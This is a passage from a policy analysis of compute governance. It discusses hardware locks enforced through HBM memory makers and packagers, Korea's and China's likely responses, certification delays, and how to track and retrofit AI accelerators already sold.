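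In a legal critique, Shao (2026) argues that the bill's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm US chip companies without making anyone safer. A conditional-supply rule would at least have an obvious penalty, since a designer that did not comply would get no memory or packaging. But it would also need careful definitions, because a vague one could stop production of a legal product.

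#### Korea's position

Two of the three memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean, and both have factories in China. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student project by Li, Anderson and colleagues, reports that in August 2025 the US government revoked the standing permissions that let the two companies send US equipment to those factories. The government also said it did not intend to license expansions or upgrades there. The paper argues that such sudden changes undermine Korea's willingness to cooperate. Korea depends on the United States for security and on China for much of its trade, so it tries to avoid choosing between them.

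China could punish the Korean companies for joining a US scheme, for example by obstructing their factories. CSIS notes that China has already responded to US chip controls by restricting critical minerals and investigating an old Nvidia acquisition. A duty that applied to all customers would be easier for Korea to defend than one aimed at China, but China would probably still object if Washington held the signing keys.

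Subsidies alone are unlikely to persuade the companies. Li and colleagues cite a US award to SK Hynix of up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. Bernstein estimates that SK Hynix sold $7.6 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026, so the award equals less than six days of HBM sales. Reliable permission to maintain the Chinese factories might be worth more to both companies and would cost the US Treasury nothing, but it would also help keep memory production going in China.

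#### Bargaining power in a shortage

While memory is scarce, a memory maker loses little by turning away an uncertified customer, and designers have a strong reason to accept the lock.

But the shortage also gives memory makers more power over governments. If a licence duty made HBM much more trouble to sell, they could move capacity to ordinary DRAM, as SK Hynix has already done for other reasons. The regulator would do better to put most of the paperwork on designers, who want the memory badly, and ask memory makers only to check a certificate and report serial numbers. The rule would also have to override existing contracts, since memory makers have promised much of their output years ahead.

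#### Delay and design secrets

Certification could delay new products. BIS has already had to postpone its deadline for approving chip designers, a simpler job. Judging whether a lock controls every useful part of a chip takes much scarcer skills than judging whether a company is trustworthy. Designers also revise their layouts to fix faults, and each revision would need at least a quick review. A regulator with too few engineers would either delay every new accelerator or approve designs it had not properly examined.

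The review would also give the regulator some of the most valuable secrets in the industry. Designers might accept this from their own government, but probably not from an international body with Chinese members. A standard lock with a published design would let reviewers concentrate on how it connects to the rest of the chip, but they would still need to see much of the layout to rule out a bypass. The packager's test reveals nothing about the layout, which is one more reason to rely on it for routine checks. If the lock were in the memory, the regulator would have to examine only a few base dies and none of the processors.

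### Accelerators already sold

A rule on suppliers cannot add a lock to accelerators already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's figures, estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and 1.1 million to China in general. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be, and the large data centres Epoch has identified hold only about 15% of the total.

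The draft treaty treats old accelerators as a danger even after new ones arrive, because the danger comes from the absolute number of uncontrolled chips, not from their share of the world's computing power. The numbers support this for the next few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. If a census found 99% of the existing chips, the missing 1% would be about 200,000, enough for at least two such runs. Using them together would be difficult because they would be scattered and of different ages, but a government might manage it.

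Owners could register their chips and have locks fitted later. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Aarne and Petrie propose starting from chip makers' sales records, then recalling some of the chips to add guarantee processors. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing an add-on device of this kind would take one to two years, and that making and fitting it would take another year. A firmware update would be quicker, but an owner who wanted to avoid the lock could refuse to install it.

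A deadline for locks would also encourage buyers to stockpile unlocked accelerators, as Chinese buyers reportedly did with HBM before the 2024 controls took effect. Locks would take years to develop, so buyers would have much longer notice. The packaging shortage would limit such a rush, because TSMC cannot quickly make many more accelerators. Ordinary sales would still add millions of unlocked chips before the first locked ones appeared.

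Memory makers and packagers could reduce this problem by starting now to record and report the serial number and first buyer of every accelerator they help to make. A later census would then begin with a nearly complete list of recent chips. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips after their sale. Keeping these records would require no new circuits, and designers would not have to hand over layouts. A government could not use the register to switch off an accelerator, but it would know which owners to ask about the ones without locks.
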